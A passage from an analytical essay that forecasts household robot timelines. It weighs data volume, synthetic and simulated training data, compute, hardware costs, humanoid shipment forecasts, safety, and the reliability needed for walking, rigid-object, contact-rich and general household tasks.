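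In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robot learning to follow the path of language models. Developers would first train a policy to imitate a very large collection of examples, then improve it by reinforcement learning in simulations built from real scenes. The essay calls web crawling a "Novelty Pump" because almost every new page contained something the model hadn't seen. Agents that build simulated scenes could do the same for robots if the scenes keep differing in useful ways, but a thousand more kitchens with the same kind of drawer wouldn't add much.

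Levine told Patel that even a much more capable AI could only rehearse in its own simulations, and would still need experience to learn about the world. An agent can look up the friction of steel or ask someone to weigh a pan, but if nobody knows how a wet towel behaves, its simulations of one will be wrong no matter how many it runs.

Forecasts for robots and for AI in general are therefore connected, more closely for some tasks than others. Someone who expects AI agents to do most software engineering by 2028 should also expect a large increase in simulated practice with boxes, doors and drawers, but has less reason to expect the same increase for cooking. A slowdown in general AI would remove much of this growth, so a forecaster who counted the two as independent reasons for optimism would be overconfident.

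### Whether robots need 100,000 years of data

The target could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 1,750 years to read, or roughly 15 million hours. Robot data would grow from a million hours to that amount in about four doublings. One company recording at Figure's August pace could collect that much in 11 months, before discarding poor footage.

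Some recent results suggest that an even smaller amount of data can be useful. The human video in NVIDIA's EgoScale project totals less than two and a half years, yet NVIDIA reports that the policy could learn some unseen skills from a single example. Xiaomi (2026) used 100,000 hours recorded without robots and collected 7,200 hours with robots in real homes. It found that prediction errors fell steadily as the data and the model grew. If robots need to supply only 1% of the 877 million hours, Ambi's total would need to double 5.5 times instead of 12.1 times.

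A new robot may also need little data of its own. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) says its Dream-1 model can control two-armed robots it has never seen, without demonstrations from them. This would let every company benefit from data collected on other companies' robots and ease the chicken-and-egg problem that Deepak Pathak described.

Goldberg could be right that robots need more training data than language models do. If they need ten times as much, and the supply doubles every year, the forecast date is 3.3 years later. The amount needed is so uncertain that the model can't reliably distinguish 2030 from 2040.

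Total hours may also be the wrong thing to forecast. Generalist found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than the volume. Progress probably depends on how quickly the data gains useful new situations, a rate nobody has measured.

### Limits other than data

A small amount of data may be enough for a robot to demonstrate a task but far too little to make it reliable enough for a product. Generalist's GEN-1 averages a 99% success rate on a set of simple jobs, and *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* quotes the company's figure of 64% for earlier models. But Generalist told The Robot Report that some tasks need a higher success rate to be useful. GEN-1's predecessor got its best results from the full pretraining dataset combined with more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves.

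Computing power could become a limit too. In November 2025, Generalist's system could process 6.85 years of experience per day of training. At that rate, one pass through 100,000 years of data would take 40 years. More processors and better compression would shorten this, but the training would still require a lot of computing power.

Hardware is getting cheaper quickly. In 2014 Levine worked with a research robot that cost $400,000, and by 2025 he was using arms that cost about $3,000 each. Dream Labs says a capable two-armed setup can cost as little as $2,000. Levine cares about cost mainly because cheaper robots mean more robots collecting data. Better AI also lets robots work with less precise hardware than a factory arm, because they can see and correct their mistakes.

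Complete humanoids cost more, and companies can't quickly produce millions of them. Fortune (2026) reports a Bank of America forecast that shipments will rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, while the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid falls from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000. If shipments grow by the same percentage each year, they will total about 2.4 million over those five years. The 23 people who answered Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected sales of 3.47 million for housework alone before 2031, which looks high next to that total.

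If 2.4 million robots each recorded one useful hour a day, they would produce 877 million hours a year. So if the bank's forecast is right, the shortage of raw hours could end soon after 2030 without any synthetic data. But customers will buy that many robots only if the robots are already useful, so synthetic data may matter most in the next few years, before large fleets exist.

In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, professional forecasters also mention energy use, speed and the number of robots needed to replace millions of workers. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks says humanoids' batteries last minutes, not hours, and that the robots are unsafe to stand near when they walk. He estimates that the danger from a fall grows with roughly the cube of a robot's weight, so a robot twice as heavy would be about eight times as dangerous. Companies can make robots lighter, but a light robot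 can't help an elderly person out of bed. Cutting the power to a balancing robot with an emergency stop button may also make it fall on someone.

Help from remote staff can hide some of these weaknesses until many robots need it at once. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm what to do. The requests came faster than staff could answer, and stopped cars blocked junctions. A company with a million household robots could face the same problem after a software update or a storm.

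Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. If robots need a new kind of touch sensor, more data won't remove that wait. Levine thinks robots mostly need a better combination of existing ideas, which is a large part of why his date is earlier.

### Walking

Simulation works so well for walking that a shortage of data no longer explains much of what limits walking robots. Rivière and Denain point out that moving around requires less precision than grasping, since a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass. Wheeled robots that rely on this tolerance already deliver food and move goods.

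Better synthetic data would do little to make a safe walking robot arrive sooner, because batteries, falls and safety rules matter more. Homes may be an exception, because they contain clutter, stairs and people who move unpredictably, and simulated homes should help with the clutter. In mid-2026 Brooks said that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any US home, even in a laboratory.

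### Rigid objects

Robots already pick rigid and packaged goods in warehouses. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability there exceeds 99% and may reach 99.9%. These systems work in places designed around them, so it is still unclear how soon robots can do similar work in ordinary rooms.

Synthetic data should change forecasts the most for tasks like putting away groceries or loading a shelf. Ai2's policy succeeded in 79% of trials in unfamiliar rooms without any real robot data, and AI agents can produce more objects and scenes of the kind it trained on. A forecast that assumes robots need 877 million hours of real data is probably too pessimistic for these tasks. The success rate still has to rise from about 80% to above 99%, and robots can achieve part of that by practising on real objects that don't break.

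### Contact-rich work

Neither simulators nor ordinary video supplies the accurate contact forces that robots need to learn to handle plugs, keys and cables. For these tasks, the multiplier may therefore be close to one, and a million hours of human video may count for much less than a million hours of robot data. Brooks's longer timeline is more plausible for these tasks than for picking up boxes.

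Teaching a robot a task like lacing shoes can take a lot of real data. According to Rivière and Denain, Google DeepMind's robot succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, and 40% of the time on a messier version after 3,000.

Factories could still automate many of these jobs well before robots have general dexterity. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids attach connectors on flexible cables with 99% reliability and at human speed. A factory can keep the parts and lighting the same and pay for data on a single task. Progress in contact-rich work will therefore probably come one job at a time, and a robot's success in a factory will be weak evidence of when a household robot can change a plug.

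### Household generality

A household robot has to combine all of these abilities in places its developers have never seen. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain judged that folding laundry and tidying a bedroom were closest to real use, while cooking was still at an early research stage. They consider transfer to new objects and places the main bottleneck. Varied human video, simulated homes and generated scenes could all help with that, so synthetic data may help robots generalize more than its effect on any single task suggests.

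People may buy a household robot long before it can do everything. Rivière and Denain think one that handled laundry and cleaning more than 90% of the time could find a large market even at around $20,000. The owner could let it work slowly, then fix its mistakes. Given the progress so far, such a robot seems plausible by about 2030, especially if a person can help it remotely.

Running a home for six months, as Levine's robot would, is much harder. At 50 chores a day, the robot would attempt about 9,100 over that period. With 99% reliability it would fail about 91 times, and some of those failures could involve broken glass, a hot stove or a flooded kitchen. Reducing them to about nine would take 99.9% reliability across all its chores. No published result comes close to that in unfamiliar homes, so 2030 looks early for full autonomy. The best reason to forecast an earlier date would be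 thousands of robots doing several kinds of chore in ordinary homes by 2028, with failure rates that fall steadily as the fleet grows.
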